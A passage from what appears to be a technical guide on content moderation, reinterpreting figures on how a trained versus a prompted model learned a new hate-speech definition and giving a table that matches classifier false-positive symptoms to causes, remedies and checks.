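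Their figures can be read more favourably. The reversal rates for each type of tweet imply that 99 of the 127 were labelled neither hateful nor offensive, so nearly all of these should have stayed up. The trained model removed 22 of the other 28 tweets and only 5 of the 99. With the prompt alone, the model reversed 61 decisions, so it must have removed at least 33 of the 99. On this reading, the model learned the new definition much better from relabelled examples than from the prompt. Newer and larger models may need fewer such examples.

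### Matching the remedy to the error

A team can usually find the cause of false positives by reading 50 to 100 recent ones and noting each post's score, the group it mentions, and whether a second reviewer agrees that the flag was wrong.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags score just above the threshold and involve no particular group | Threshold too low | Raise the threshold | Precision rises on new posts, and recall stays acceptable for every group |
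| Harmless posts about one group score high, and the training data has few of them | Missing negatives | Add varied negatives along with hateful examples about the same group | Fewer wrong flags for that group at the same recall |
| A few known terms cause most errors, and there is no budget for reviews | Classifier relies on those terms | Penalise their influence, or train on the hardest examples | Fewer wrong flags on the platform's own posts as well as on news |
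| Rechecking finds harmless training posts labelled hateful, often in one dialect | Labelling mistakes | Have speakers of the dialect correct the labels | Fewer wrong flags on newly labelled posts in that dialect |
| The latest batch of negatives made no difference | Enough examples of that kind | Stop, or collect a kind that still causes errors | False positive rate falls on newly reviewed posts |
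| Policy changes often, or there are too few labels to train on | Classifier cannot follow the policy | Use a policy-reading model and test its wording | Both error rates for each group, on posts labelled under the current policy |
| Reviewers change their minds after seeing the thread or video | Missing context | Supply the context, or send the post to a person | Fewer errors on the same posts when the model has the context |
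| Informed reviewers remain divided | Disputed meaning | Write a rule, or leave the decision to people | Reviewers agree more often when they apply the rule |
| Errors jump on the day the policy changes | Labels follow the old definition | Relabel the affected training and test posts | Error rates recover on a test set labelled under the new definition |
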